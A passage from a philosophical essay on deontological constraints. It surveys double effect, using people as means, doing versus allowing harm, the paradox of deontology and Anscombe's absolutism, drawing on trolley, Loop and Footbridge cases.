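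But suppose you are in your uncle's will and send him out *hoping* that lightning will strike. He has no more right not to be asked than before, so the stricter standard still doesn't apply. McMahan thinks this is a mistake, because your intention changes the moral character of your act. His revised version raises a special objection to an act if the agent intends an effect on someone that is itself harmful, or that the agent believes will bring significant harm or a high probability of it. The terror bomber meets this condition because he knows that bombing people harms them. You also meet it when you send your uncle out hoping he will die, because you intend to expose him to the risk. McMahan adds that some facts cancel the objection, such as the victim's consent or guilt or, in the jury case, a duty to do what the agent intends.

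Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, doubt that direct harm is always harder to justify. They imagine a bomb in a library, next to some valuable books. In one version, you send Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to carry it away, and it kills her. In another, you carry it to the far end of the room, leave it on the table where Mary is working and run. Either way, you save the books and Mary dies. Her involvement serves your purpose only if she carries the bomb, so Quinn should say that leaving it beside her is easier to justify. Fischer and colleagues find it no easier to justify. The example would be a poor test in any case, because saving books comes nowhere near justifying Mary's death, and it is difficult to judge which of two acts is less justified when both are so far from being justified.

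### Using a person: Loop and the hateful switchman

Other philosophers, including Larry Alexander and Alec Walen, defend a constraint against using another person's body, labour or talents without that person's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such views patient-centred because they are based on the victim's rights rather than the agent's state of mind. The test is whether the agent could have achieved the good result without using any of these things. The constraint therefore forbids what the surgeon does in Transplant, but it does not forbid turning the trolley in Trolley.

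Thomson's Loop case challenges this test. It is like Trolley, except that the siding curves round and rejoins the main track. If the siding were empty, a trolley turned onto it would come back and kill the five from the other direction. Turning the trolley saves them only because it hits the one worker on the siding and stops. The use-based constraint therefore forbids turning it. Thomson found it hard to believe that an extra stretch of track could make so much difference, and survey respondents disagree about the case.

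The implications of double effect are less clear. On the most natural reading, the collision is the means of saving the five, so turning the trolley is wrong, as is pushing the man in Footbridge. The defence that the switchman needs only the worker's bulk, not his death, would also excuse the push. Frances Kamm offers a better defence. She distinguishes doing something *in order to* produce an effect from doing it *because* the effect will occur. The switchman turns the trolley to get it away from the five. He would not turn it if it were going to come back and hit them, so he acts because the worker will stop it, but he need not be aiming at the collision. If Kamm is right, double effect can permit turning the trolley even though the use-based constraint forbids it.

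The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that theories focused on the agent permit turning the trolley in Loop. This is clearest for theories that forbid killing but make an exception for redirecting an existing threat. Under these theories, the switchman's intention doesn't matter, and he is still redirecting a threat despite the extra track.

Double effect and a purely causal test disagree more sharply if the switchman doesn't know that the siding loops back and thinks he is in an ordinary Trolley case. He does not intend the collision on anyone's account of intention, so double effect permits him to turn the trolley. But the worker's body still saves the five, so by the causal test the switchman uses the worker without consent, although nobody could blame him for it.

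The two approaches also differ when the agent has a bad motive. Suppose a switchman in the ordinary Trolley case sees that the man on the siding is someone he hates, and turns the trolley to kill him, knowing that this will also save the five. He intends the death, so he violates double effect. But he does not use the man's body to save anyone, so the use-based constraint permits the act, and his hatred affects only how much we should blame him.

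I find it hard to accept that the hateful switchman must let five people die because of how he feels about a sixth.

If the switchman asked a bystander whether he may turn the trolley, the bystander would consider who is on the tracks, not the switchman's motives. A defender of double effect could reply that the switchman may turn it as long as he does so to save the five. But this assumes that people can choose which of their reasons to act on, which is controversial. The case is also a weaker objection to the principle about means than to double effect as a whole, because the death is the switchman's end, not his means.

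The table compares the verdicts, assuming that the fat man's head is outside the cave, so he would survive the flood. Harm counts as intended here if it is very close to what the agent intends.

| Case | Double effect | No use without consent | No killing except by redirecting a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Footbridge | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Loop | Forbids if the collision is a means; permits on Kamm's account | Forbids | Permits |
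| Trolley turned out of hatred | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Blowing up the potholer | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |

The use-based constraint permits the dynamite because the potholer's body is no help to his companions, who would have escaped easily if he had not been there. Nor does the constraint cover killing someone out of spite, since the killer makes no use of the victim's body. Its defenders have to condemn such killings on other grounds, usually that they do more harm than good. Many deontologists find this odd, since they regard killing the innocent as the clearest example of what a constraint forbids. But the constraint is very strict about use. If everyone in a lifeboat will starve unless they kill and eat one of the group, it forbids the killing even though the victim would have died anyway.

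### Doing and allowing

Double effect is different from the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone who holds a child's head under water does harm, while someone who sees a child drowning and walks on allows it. Both bombers do harm, so this distinction cannot separate them. A person can also allow harm intentionally, for example by letting a relative drown to inherit a fortune.

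The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out Foot's account of the difference between doing and allowing harm, which is based on the sequence of events that leads to the harm. You do harm if you start the sequence or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. You allow harm if you fail to stop the sequence, or if you remove something that was holding it back. This differs slightly from the distinction between acting and not acting. Foot noted that an actor who stays at home on opening night spoils the play and does not merely allow it to be spoiled.

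Foot thought this distinction explained her cases better than double effect did. We have negative duties not to injure people and positive duties to help them, and the negative duties are generally stricter. The tram driver will kill either one person or five, so he should kill as few as he can. The judge must choose between killing one person and failing to save five, and his duty not to kill is stricter.

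Foot's main evidence against double effect is a hospital case. The staff can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom they cannot move. Making the gas seems clearly wrong, yet double effect appears to permit it, because his death would not help save the five and saving five lives seems a proportionate reason. The case is a strong reason to think there is a constraint on harming people even as a side effect. It does not show that using people is no worse than harming them as a side effect, and Foot allowed that using someone might decide some cases.

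Foot's own explanation fails for the version of Trolley in which a bystander is at the switch. The bystander is not driving the trolley, so, like the judge, she must choose between killing one person and letting five die. Most people still think she may turn the trolley. Thomson, who introduced this version, eventually decided that they were wrong. She imagined that the bystander could also turn the trolley onto herself. Few of us would do that, and Thomson argued that we may not force a stranger to make a sacrifice that we would refuse to make ourselves. Fitzpatrick replied that morality cannot require the bystander to give up her life, but that she still has a compelling reason to reduce the number of deaths.

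Even if the bystander is permitted to turn the trolley, killing could still be worse than letting die. Kamm imagines a case with five people on each track. If killing were no worse, it would not matter whether the bystander turned the trolley, but clearly she must leave it alone.

The best-known argument against the distinction comes from James Rachels, who compared two men with something to gain from a young cousin's death.

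James Rachels compared two imaginary cases. In the first, Smith drowns a boy in the bath. In the second, Jones goes in intending to drown a boy, finds him already unconscious under the water, and watches him die. Jones seems just as bad as Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

Quinn replied, in a companion to his article on double effect, that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad the act is when nothing justifies it. The police need less reason than your neighbours do to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified police raid is at least as bad as an unjustified break-in by a neighbour. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so comparing them cannot show whether one would have needed more. Kamm suggests a test that separates them. She thinks that if killing the culprit would somehow bring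 the boy back to life, we would be permitted to kill Smith for that purpose but not Jones.

### Whether the distinctions matter to the victim

A woman killed when a bomb destroys her house loses the same years of life whether the pilot was aiming at her or at the factory next door. She loses the same years if a passer-by could have pulled her from the ruins but did not. She would have no reason beforehand to give up anything she valued to die in one of these ways rather than another. If constraints exist for the sake of the people they protect, it is puzzling that they depend on differences those people have no reason to care about. The reply that she cares about not being *wronged* assumes that some of these deaths would wrong her more than others, which is what the distinctions were supposed to explain.

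Quinn's answer, for the distinction between doing and allowing harm, is that people have reason to care about having a say over their own bodies as well as about how they die. If others may injure or kill you whenever they stand to gain more than you would lose, your wishes never decide whether they may do so, and your body "seems rather to belong to the human community". On this view, a constraint against doing harm gives you authority over your body throughout your life, even if nobody ever threatens you.

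Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this does not explain why the constraint should be against *doing* harm, since a rule that protected only the upper half of your body would also give you some say over it. Fiona Woollard tries to explain the focus on doing harm with the idea of imposition. I intrude on what is yours if I injure you, but a moral requirement to save you no matter how much I must give up would also let your needs intrude on what is mine. She argues that for our bodies to belong to us, we need both protection from harm and some freedom not to help, and that the distinction between doing and allowing harm gives us both.

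Samuel Scheffler's reply starts from the agent instead. He argues that holding yourself to any moral standard means regulating your own conduct, which is something you do rather than allow to happen. He concludes that people who hold one another responsible must give special importance to what they do. His argument may show that we need some distinction between doing and allowing, but it leaves open exactly where to draw it.

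None of this explains why harming someone as a means should be worse than harming them as a side effect. The patient killed by the fumes loses control over his body as completely as the patient killed for his organs. Quinn argued that someone who harms people as a means treats them as existing for his purposes. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that if this refers to the agent's attitude, it cannot make an act wrong. She imagines a surgeon who would happily kill the healthy patient in Transplant, but holds back because a senior colleague would disapprove and he wants a promotion. His reason for sparing the patient depends on seeing him as available for use, so if acting from that attitude were wrong, sparing the patient would be wrong.

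Another explanation, which Walen has developed, depends on whether respecting the victim's refusal would leave other people worse off than if the victim had been absent. If the worker on the siding in Trolley could forbid the switchman to turn the trolley, the five would die because he happened to be there. The patient in Transplant leaves nobody worse off by refusing, since the five would have died even if he had never existed. The patient therefore has a stronger claim than the worker, although both would lose their lives, and this difference doesn't depend on anyone's attitude. The same reasoning explains why the potholer's claim might be weaker than the patient's, since his companions would have walked out of the cave if he had not been in the way.

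## Why a constraint forbids one breach even to prevent five

The healthy patient in Transplant may have a strong claim against being killed, but other people have the same claim, and sometimes the only way to stop someone else from violating it several times is to kill one person. Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, changes Footbridge to show this. A villain has tied five strangers to the track, sent a trolley towards them and fled. You can still block the trolley by pushing the large man off the bridge, which would kill one innocent person but prevent the villain from killing five.

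In the ordinary Footbridge case, a defender of the constraint can say that a killing is worse than an accidental death. That doesn't help here, because someone is killed whether or not you push. Whatever makes killing an innocent person bad, there will be more of it if you refuse to push. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology, though it is more of a puzzle than a logical contradiction.

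The puzzle depends on the difference between two rules that Hammerton (2017) compares in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*. The first is a constraint that forbids each agent to kill innocent people. The second, which is not a constraint, requires each agent to minimise the killing of innocent people. Most of us will never be able to prevent killings by killing someone, so the rules will never conflict for us. But on the bridge, the first rule forbids the push and the second requires it.

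### Side constraints and the charge of irrationality

Robert Nozick gave the puzzle its modern form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He called the view that we should minimise violations of rights a "utilitarianism of rights". He held instead that rights are side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuing any goal, including the goal of reducing violations. He then asked whether it is irrational for someone who cares about people's rights to refuse to violate one right when that would protect several.

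Nozick's answer was Kantian. People may not be sacrificed or used for others' ends without their consent, because each is a separate person with only one life. The benefits to the five do not compensate the large man for being pushed. The separateness of persons explains why he has a complaint, but the villain's victims also have only one life each. Someone impressed by that separateness might conclude that as few people as possible should be sacrificed. Nozick left open whether side constraints still hold when breaching them would avert a catastrophe.

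Samuel Scheffler stated the charge of irrationality more exactly. If you accept that a goal is desirable, and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, then other things being equal it is rational to choose that option. Scheffler thought believers in constraints must regard violations as undesirable, since otherwise they could not explain why nobody should commit them. Yet they tell us to act in a way that leads to more violations. He concluded that constraints have a "distinct air of paradox".

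One reply is that a constraint doesn't set a goal. Bruns compares this to the children's game Operation, in which you lose if your tweezers touch the metal edge. Once you have touched it, you gain nothing by avoiding a second touch. Similarly, someone whose aim is that *no* killings occur will fail on the bridge whatever they do, and they need not also aim to keep the number low. This defeats the accusation that believers in constraints are bad at pursuing their own goal.

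But the five people on the track matter in a way that points in a game do not. If you could easily hold back a man who was about to throw a child into a pond, you ought to do it, so we have reasons to prevent violations as well as reasons not to commit them. Bruns thinks the puzzle survives for this reason. He argues that a solution must identify something that minimising violations would not promote, and explain why this should matter more to us than what happens to the five. Many proposed solutions do only the first.

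### Duties that belong to the agent

The most common proposal is that constraints are agent-relative, meaning that they govern what each person must do or avoid, not what everyone should bring about. Derek Parfit coined the term in 1979 for a distinction Thomas Nagel had drawn in 1970.

Promises are the easiest example. In Hammerton (2020), *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, Sylvia has promised to be at a friend's birthday party at two o'clock and has just hailed the last taxi. Two strangers also need it to keep comparable promises. If Sylvia gives up the taxi, one promise will be broken instead of two. Still, it seems that she may keep the taxi, and perhaps must, because the promise to her friend is her own.

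It is less clear that this works for killing. You never made the large man a promise, and you owe everybody the duty not to kill them. Defenders of the proposal rely on a more general idea, expressed by Bernard Williams, that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do. The villain is responsible for the five killings and you would be responsible for the push, so your first concern should be not to push.

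The obvious objection is that this is self-absorbed, because you are thinking about whether *you* will be a killer when five people are about to die. Shelly Kagan asked why the harm other people do should concern you less than the harm you do, when you can control both. Critics often describe such an agent as wanting clean hands even if other people are harmed as a result.

Ulrike Heuer defends a more radical version, arguing that nobody has any reason to prevent rights violations as such, because we cannot make other people act for the right reasons. But she accepts that we have reasons to prevent what would *happen* to the victims. Bruns points out that this concession brings the puzzle back, since five people would still die. Heuer concludes that the difficulty lies in the ethics of killing and not in constraints generally, but it seems to arise for torture and enslavement too.

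### Killing one person to prevent yourself from killing five

Agent-relativity also faces a harder version of the puzzle, in which all the killings are yours. In an example from Frances Kamm, you have planted a bomb that will kill five people in a shopping mall. You now regret it, but you can save them only by pushing a sixth person onto the bomb. If you should minimize the number of people *you* kill, you should push, but most people who believe in constraints think you may not.

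Heuer accepts that you may push, since you will be a killer either way and might as well kill one person as five. Johnson (2019) rejects this in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, arguing that constraints are relative to times as well as agents. On this kind of view, the constraint forbids you to kill *now*. You were wrong to plant the bomb, but that doesn't permit you to commit another killing today.

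Hammerton compares the possible rules by giving Sylvia more promises to keep. In one case, three promises are due now, and she can keep either one of them or the other two. In another, one promise is due now and two are due next week, and again she can keep either the one or the two. Four rules give the same verdict in the taxi case but different verdicts in these cases.

| Rule | The taxi | One promise or two, all due now | One promise due now or two due next week |
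|---|---|---|---|
| Do not break promises | Keep her promise | Wrong whatever she does | Wrong whatever she does |
| Do not break promises if you are able to keep them all | Keep her promise | No verdict | No verdict |
| Minimise your own promise-breaking | Keep her promise | Break the one | Break the one |
| At each moment, minimise your promise-breaking at that moment | Keep her promise | Break the one | Break the two |

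Hammerton objects that the first two rules give Sylvia no guidance when she most needs it. The same problem arises for killing, since "do not kill" gives no useful guidance to Foot's tram driver, who will kill either one person or five. The rule about each moment does better because under it the driver should steer towards the one and the repentant bomber should not push, which is what most believers in constraints want.

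However, a rule about the present moment strengthens the charge of self-absorption. The bomber would be letting his own earlier act kill five people so that he can avoid killing one person now. It is hard to see why the time of a killing should matter so much to anyone, especially to the people in the mall.

Bruns finds another way to handle the bomb case in the work of Richard Brook, one that doesn't depend on whose killing it is or when it happens. If wrongdoing consists in what people intend or attempt, the bomber did wrong when he set the bomb, and nothing he does later can undo that. Pushing the sixth person would add a wrong without removing any. The same is true on the bridge, where the villain has already acted. But this only shows that pushing wouldn't reduce the number of *wrongs*. It would still save five lives, and we need to know why that isn't enough to justify it.

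### The agent's relation to the victim

Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, keeps the focus on the agent but tries to remove the self-concern by basing constraints on the relation between the agent and the people the agent would wrong. On such a view, you should refuse to push the large man because of what you would be doing *to him*, and your own moral record is irrelevant. This is much closer to how a decent person would think, since someone who can't bring herself to push him is probably thinking about him and not about herself.

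Steuwer argues that his account also explains why we may not minimise our own violations. The bomb case is a difficult test for it, because the bomber is already the would-be killer of the five people in the mall as well as of anyone he pushes. A natural defence is that he owes something to each of them separately, and cannot make up for wronging five people by wronging a sixth. The bridge case raises a further difficulty, because you are the large man's potential killer but also stand in a relation to the five, as the only person who can rescue them. A defender of the account has to show that the first relation matters more, which takes us back to the claim that negative duties are stricter than positive ones.

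### Inviolability

Kamm looks for the explanation in the victim. She thinks constraints express a status that every person has, which she calls inviolability. How inviolable you are depends on what people are permitted to do to you, not on what they actually do. The villain's victims keep this status when he kills them, since he had no right to do it. But if it were *permissible* to push the large man, everyone would be less inviolable, including the five whom the push would save. So we can't protect inviolability by pushing him. Kamm writes that without constraints we would have to live with "a less sublime and elevated conception of ourselves".

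This account gives you no special concern with your own actions, so it isn't self-absorbed. It also explains the bomb case, because the sixth person is as inviolable to a repentant bomber as to anyone else. Bruns, who defends a version of the account, thinks it shows that constraints can belong to a morality whose aims everyone shares.

Kagan objects that inviolability isn't the only status that matters. If people may not kill one person to save five, each of us becomes more inviolable but also less *saveable*, because others may not kill someone to rescue us. It isn't obvious that a being whom nobody may sacrifice is more important than one whom others may do anything necessary to save. Greater inviolability also isn't always better. Kamm herself observes that a person whom nobody may kill even in self-defence would be more inviolable than we are, and few people would want murderers to have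 that status.

It is also suspicious to argue that we have a moral status because it would be good to have. Even if we do have it, someone tied to the track could reasonably prefer to have a slightly lower status and stay alive. Bruns replies that it is not irrational to put people's moral standing before what happens to them, but he doesn't claim to have an argument that would convince someone who starts from the opposite view.

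### Whether five wrongs are worse than one

All these answers accept that five killings are in some sense worse than one. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), John Taurek denied the similar claim that five deaths are a greater loss than one. He imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needed all of it or five people who each needed a fifth. He thought he might as well toss a coin, because each of the five would lose his own life but nobody would suffer a loss five times as great.

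If Taurek is right that losses to different people don't add up, wrongs to different people might not add up either. The villain would wrong five people and you would wrong one, but nobody would suffer the sum of the five wrongs. Refusing to push would then not mean accepting a greater evil, and the paradox would disappear.

The view that five deaths are no worse than one is very hard to accept. It implies that the bystander in Trolley has no reason to turn the trolley away from the five, and she seems to have a reason not to, since turning it would kill the worker on the siding. A rescuer with one rope would have no reason to throw it to two drowning strangers instead of one. Hammerton lists a principle against adding harms together among three unattractive options for deontologists. The other two are constraints that give no guidance in cases like Sylvia's and constraints that turn out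 to be a form of consequentialism.

A more moderate view is that we may not add up *small* losses to outweigh a large one. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, gives the example of inflicting a severe headache on Juan to spare several other people a mild one. Even if their headaches last longer in total, none is as bad as Juan's, so he has more at stake than any of them and can reasonably refuse. This seems right about headaches, but on the bridge each of the five stands to lose as much as the large man.

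Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have defended ways of letting numbers count without adding up losses. If one stranger is drowning on each side, their claims balance. If a second stranger appears on one side, she must make a difference, or we would be treating her as if she weren't there. That gives the rescuer a reason to save the two, and it can give the bystander a reason to turn the trolley. But the same reasoning seems to favor killing the large man on the bridge. His claim not to be killed balances the claim of one of the villain's victims, which leaves four. To block this conclusion, a defender of the constraint must say that a claim to rescue cannot balance a claim against being used. That may be true, but it restates the constraint without explaining it.

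### What we should hope will happen

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has a newer objection, about preferences instead of duties. His first version, *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020), starts from how odd it is to prefer five killings to one. The fact that the one death would prevent the others can't by itself explain this preference. If lightning killed one person and this prevented five murders, everyone would think that better than the five murders. So a believer in constraints has to say it matters that a *person* does the killing.

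Chappell gives the full argument in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021). Five murderers are each about to kill a different victim, and a sixth man, the protagonist, might be able to stop them by killing someone else. There are four outcomes to compare:

- **Five Killings:** the protagonist does nothing, and the five victims die.
- **One Killing to Prevent Five:** he kills one person, and this saves the five.
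- **Failed Prevention:** he kills one person to save the five, but they die anyway.
- **Six Killings:** he kills one person for fun, and the five die as well.

Chappell assumes that people should prefer a permissible act to a wrong one, and that bystanders should share this preference. He takes the second assumption from Kieran Setiya, who accepts constraints and thinks that if you should not harm someone to benefit others, you should not want anyone else to do it either. Chappell argues from these assumptions in four steps.

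1. Five Killings is preferable to One Killing to Prevent Five, because the constraint forbids the protagonist to kill.
2. One Killing to Prevent Five is *vastly* preferable to Failed Prevention. Once the protagonist has killed someone, we should desperately hope that the five survive. "Vastly" means by more than the difference that one extra murder usually makes.
3. Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings. The same six people die, and trying to save lives is no worse a motive than killing for fun.
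4. Five Killings is *not* vastly preferable to Six Killings, since they differ by exactly one murder.

These steps are inconsistent if the distances between outcomes add up. Suppose Five Killings scores −5 and Six Killings scores −6. One Killing to Prevent Five has to score below −5, and Failed Prevention can't score below −6. So Failed Prevention is less than one point worse, the equivalent of less than one murder, although five more people die in it. In *Preference and Prevention* (2022), Chappell concludes that we must reject constraints because they are incompatible with taking their violations seriously.

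Setiya had already tried to explain why One Killing to Prevent Five is worse than Five Killings. In his view, when a person will die unless someone wrongly kills another, the situation is ethically as bad as if that person were going to die anyway. He says "the damage has been done", and killing the stranger only makes things worse. Chappell replies that if the damage is already done, it can't matter very much whether the five survive. This is a strong reply, and it also counts against anyone who agrees with Brook that the important wrong is complete once the murderers have acted.

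Other believers in constraints can reject the assumption about bystanders. A reader of Chappell's 2020 version pointed out that preferring *that* something happen is different from preferring *to do* it. The friends waiting for the two strangers may well hope Sylvia gives up the taxi, but this doesn't show that she ought to. Similarly, we might hope the protagonist kills one person and saves five, while thinking he ought not to. Chappell answers that if everyone rightly hopes he will do it, it is unclear why he should care that it is "wrong".

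This way out is much easier for someone who thinks constraints are agent-relative than for someone like Kamm. If the protagonist's duty comes from his own special responsibility, the rest of us can hope that he violates it. But if the constraint exists because of a status that we all have reason to respect, that hope is strange. So the accounts that best avoid the charge of self-absorption are the most vulnerable to Chappell's argument.

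They could instead deny that the distances add up. The order of the four outcomes is consistent, and the contradiction appears only when we put them all on one scale. A defender could say that saving the five doesn't justify killing someone, so it doesn't count in favour of One Killing to Prevent Five when we compare it with Five Killings. Once the killing has happened, there is nothing left to justify, and saving the five counts fully. This seems reasonable as an account of justification, but it is more awkward as an account of what to hope for, because the five people's survival is just as valuable to them in both comparisons.

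People who hope for the wrong act face a further problem. The blog post *Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?* describes two victims, both suffering at level 3. Two other people could each reduce a different victim's suffering by two levels, but would raise the other victim's by one. You can press a button that enables both to do this, and they will, which would leave both victims at level 2. Pressing the button seems clearly right, yet all it does is enable two acts that a constraint on harming would forbid.

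A believer in constraints might answer that neither act is wrong as part of a package that both victims have reason to welcome. The post objects that any harmful act looks acceptable if we pair it with the right past event. For example, we could pair a man's killing with the medicine that saved his life as a child. But nobody could have offered him those two events as a package, whereas the button offers both victims a single arrangement from which they gain. The case also concerns harming people in general. Neither victim's extra pain has to be the *means* of relieving the other's, so someone who accepts only the principle about means can press the button.

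### Restating constraints as goals

Scheffler's puzzle depends on the assumption that everyone should have the same goals. Portmore, following Amartya Sen and others, drops this assumption. He proposes that each person should give more weight to the goal of not breaking promises or committing murder *themselves* than to the goal of reducing such acts overall. The right act is then the one whose prospects the agent ought to prefer. You should not push the large man, because not being a murderer should matter more to you than preventing the villain's five murders. The villain, if he were in your position, should give the same priority to his own conduct.

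Portmore calls this a form of consequentialism, but unlike consequentialism as most people understand it, it ranks outcomes by what a particular person ought to prefer, which need not be what is best. For instance, he thinks he should prefer that rescuers save his daughter rather than a stranger, even if saving the stranger would be slightly better impartially.

The proposal removes the appearance of irrationality, since nobody has to act against their own goals. It also handles exceptions easily. Suppose you have promised to help a friend move house. You should not break the promise just to prevent two other people from breaking similar ones. But it seems permissible to break it to save someone from losing a limb, to prevent a thousand broken promises, or to avoid breaking five of your own later. Believers in side constraints have to write all these exceptions into the constraint, whereas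 Portmore needs only several goals of different weights. He adds that they need such goals anyway, to explain why we should save lives when no constraint forbids it, and why we regret breaking a promise even when we had to.

Something does seem to get lost when a constraint is treated as a goal. Kant thought that persons have dignity, a worth "above all price" that nobody can trade for anything else. Portmore grants that a side constraint expresses this by limiting what anyone may do to a person for the sake of *any* end. If not killing is one of your goals, it can in principle be traded against the others. You could prevent this by giving it lexical priority, so that no amount of any other goal outweighs it. The verdicts would then match those of an absolute side constraint, but the explanation would differ. Pushing the large man would be wrong because of how you ought to rank your goals,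 not because of a limit on how anyone may treat him.

Portmore thinks his proposal has no disadvantages. But the charge of self-absorption applies to it at least as strongly as to other agent-relative views, because it gives you the goal of not committing murder yourself. Bruns argues that no restatement of this kind can explain why such a goal should matter more than what happens to the five.

The restatement also changes how the principle about means could be foundational. With a side constraint, a surgeon can know that she must not kill the healthy patient before she knows what her goals should be. On Portmore's account, she first has to know what she ought to prefer, even if not killing has lexical priority. So anyone who wants the principle to be a condition that every act must meet before its benefits count has to keep the side constraint and answer Scheffler another way.

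## The case for absolute constraints as preconditions of deliberation

In Elizabeth Anscombe's view, a just person does not treat killing the innocent as an option, and so does not compare it with what it would prevent. She would have said that Scheffler's puzzle mistakenly assumes that someone who refuses to kill an innocent person has made this comparison and found the killing worse.

### The protest against Truman's degree

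Anscombe became briefly famous for defending this view in 1956, when Oxford, where she taught philosophy, proposed an honorary degree for Harry Truman and she announced that she would oppose it. Truman had ordered the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *Mr. Truman’s Degree* (1956), Anscombe recounted that someone rallied the dons of St John's College by warning that "the women are up to something in Convocation". According to The Tablet's *How Elizabeth Anscombe’s protest changed the course of moral philosophy*, only three other people voted with her, and Truman came to receive his degree on 20 June.

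In her pamphlet, Anscombe argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to one's ends is always murder. By "innocent" she meant people who are not harming anyone, rather than people who are blameless. In war, this includes everyone who is neither fighting nor supplying the fighters with the means to fight. A conscript under arms is not innocent, even when he is asleep, but he becomes innocent if he surrenders. A farmer is innocent even though his wheat may feed the troops. Anscombe admitted that there are borderline cases but still thought a line should be drawn, and the people of Hiroshima were not a borderline case.

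She did not deny that the bombs had probably saved a huge number of lives. Without them the Allies would have invaded Japan, and a great many soldiers, prisoners and civilians would have died. She pointed out that the Allies had created this choice themselves by insisting on unconditional surrender when Japan wanted to negotiate, but her verdict doesn't depend on that. She held the second of the two beliefs that G. E. Moore distinguished, that doing evil would be wrong even if it had the best results.

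Anscombe also blamed pacifism, which she considered false, for weakening people's idea of murder. Someone who thinks all killing in war is evil, but war is sometimes unavoidable, may conclude that once they accept the evil, it no longer matters whom they kill.

### The charge against English moral philosophy

The pamphlet ends by suggesting that Oxford's moral philosophy helps explain why so many people there were willing to honour Truman. Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, extended the charge to every well-known English moral philosopher since Henry Sidgwick. Moore derived every duty from results, Ross did not, and R. M. Hare denied that moral judgements describe facts. Anscombe thought these differences trifling, because none of the three could say both that killing the innocent as a means is always wrong and that anyone who thinks otherwise is mistaken. Ross allowed the national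 interest to outweigh the duty not to condemn an innocent man. Hare allowed people to adopt a principle of never killing the innocent, but had no grounds for saying that someone who rejected it was mistaken. Anscombe therefore applied "consequentialism" to many people who are now called deontologists, including anyone who accepts a threshold.

She traced the decline to Sidgwick's definition of intention, on which people intend every consequence they foresee. Suppose a man who supports a child must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, where he could not support the child. If he would be as responsible for this foreseen loss of support as for deliberately abandoning the child, he has to weigh how bad abandonment is against how bad the disgraceful act is, and he may well choose the act. Once he reasons like this, only the expected consequences matter. An absolutist therefore needs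 some version of the distinction between intended and foreseen harm.

In the article's most notorious remark, Anscombe says she does not want to argue with someone who thinks "in advance" that it is an open question whether to exclude procuring the execution of an innocent person from consideration, and that such a person "shows a corrupt mind". She adds in a footnote that someone who wonders about it when actually facing the choice is only a normally tempted human being. When she read the paper aloud, a listener asked about a government that must execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen bomb war. She doubted that giving in to people who made such a demand would prevent the war. She also said that nobody can know in advance that there will be no other way out, such as pretending to comply while arranging the man's escape.

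Teichmann (2018), in *Are There Any Intrinsically Unjust Acts?*, points out that if nobody can say in advance what the possibilities will be, as this argument holds, then nobody can say that a way out will exist. So Anscombe still needs to explain why one should refuse when there is none.

### Why the constraint is not a heavy weight

An argument in Moore's *Principia Ethica* seems to force absolutists to weigh consequences. An act undeniably has consequences, he wrote, and anyone who says they don't matter is already comparing their value with the act's. On this view, someone who says murder is wrong whatever the consequences must think murder so bad that no consequences could make up for it.

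In *Understanding Anscombe's Absolutism*, Bierson (2024) reconstructs Anscombe's reply from unpublished notebooks. She thought that absolutists who accept Moore's description have already lost the argument, because it commits them to ranking every situation that contains a murder below every situation that doesn't. She called it absurd to judge that peace, joy, prosperity and affection, together with one murder, are worse than universal strife, sorrow and hatred without one. Appealing to the stain on your own character does not help, since it is no more plausible that this stain is worse than letting thousands of people die.

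She also used one of Moore's own techniques against him. Moore had argued that "good" cannot mean "pleasant", because we can sensibly ask whether something pleasant is good. Anscombe observed that we can just as sensibly ask whether a murder with the best possible results is a good action. So no one has to accept Moore's comparison just because of what "good" means. Moore himself conceded something close to this in 1912.

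The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Anscombe with philosophers who tell each of us to keep our own agency free of moral taint. Bierson argues that Anscombe rejected this view. In her notes, Anscombe objects to murder because it wrongs the victim, for whom death is a great evil. Stuchlik (2024), in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*, slightly complicates this by citing an unpublished paper in which Anscombe says that people can be defiled only by what they do themselves. But she offered this as one way in which the prohibition recognises human worth, alongside the protection it gives to victims, and she did not weigh the defilement against other people's deaths.

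### The shelf and the chessboard

Anscombe's own account depends on a distinction between two ways of explaining why someone can't do something. Suppose you are about to pull out a box, and a friend says, "You can't move that, the shelf will fall down." You could reply that it's worth it because an important document has slipped behind the shelf, or you could suggest moving the shelf first. Both replies make sense because a falling shelf is a bad result that you can accept for the sake of something better or find a way to avoid. Anscombe called this kind of explanation a reason.

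Now suppose that a child who is learning chess tries to move a pawn forward two squares after it has already moved. You explain that this is against the rules. In Bierson's version of the example, the child might give either of two replies that match the ones about the shelf:

- "I know it's bad to break the rules, but it's worth it this time, because I need to make your queen retreat."
- "Then let's change the rules, so that pawns can always move two squares."

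The rules of chess determine which moves there are, and a player then considers which of them is best. A rule that works this way is a framework rule, and Anscombe used the Greek word *logos* for this kind of explanation. The child who wants to chase the queen treats breaking the rule as a drawback to be weighed against the gain. Answering that the queen isn't worth it would repeat the child's mistake, because no gain could make the move available. The suggestion about changing the rules rests on the same misunderstanding. Even if changing them took no effort, players would have no reason to change them to reduce rule-breaking, because they don't follow the rules to avoid something bad about breaking them.

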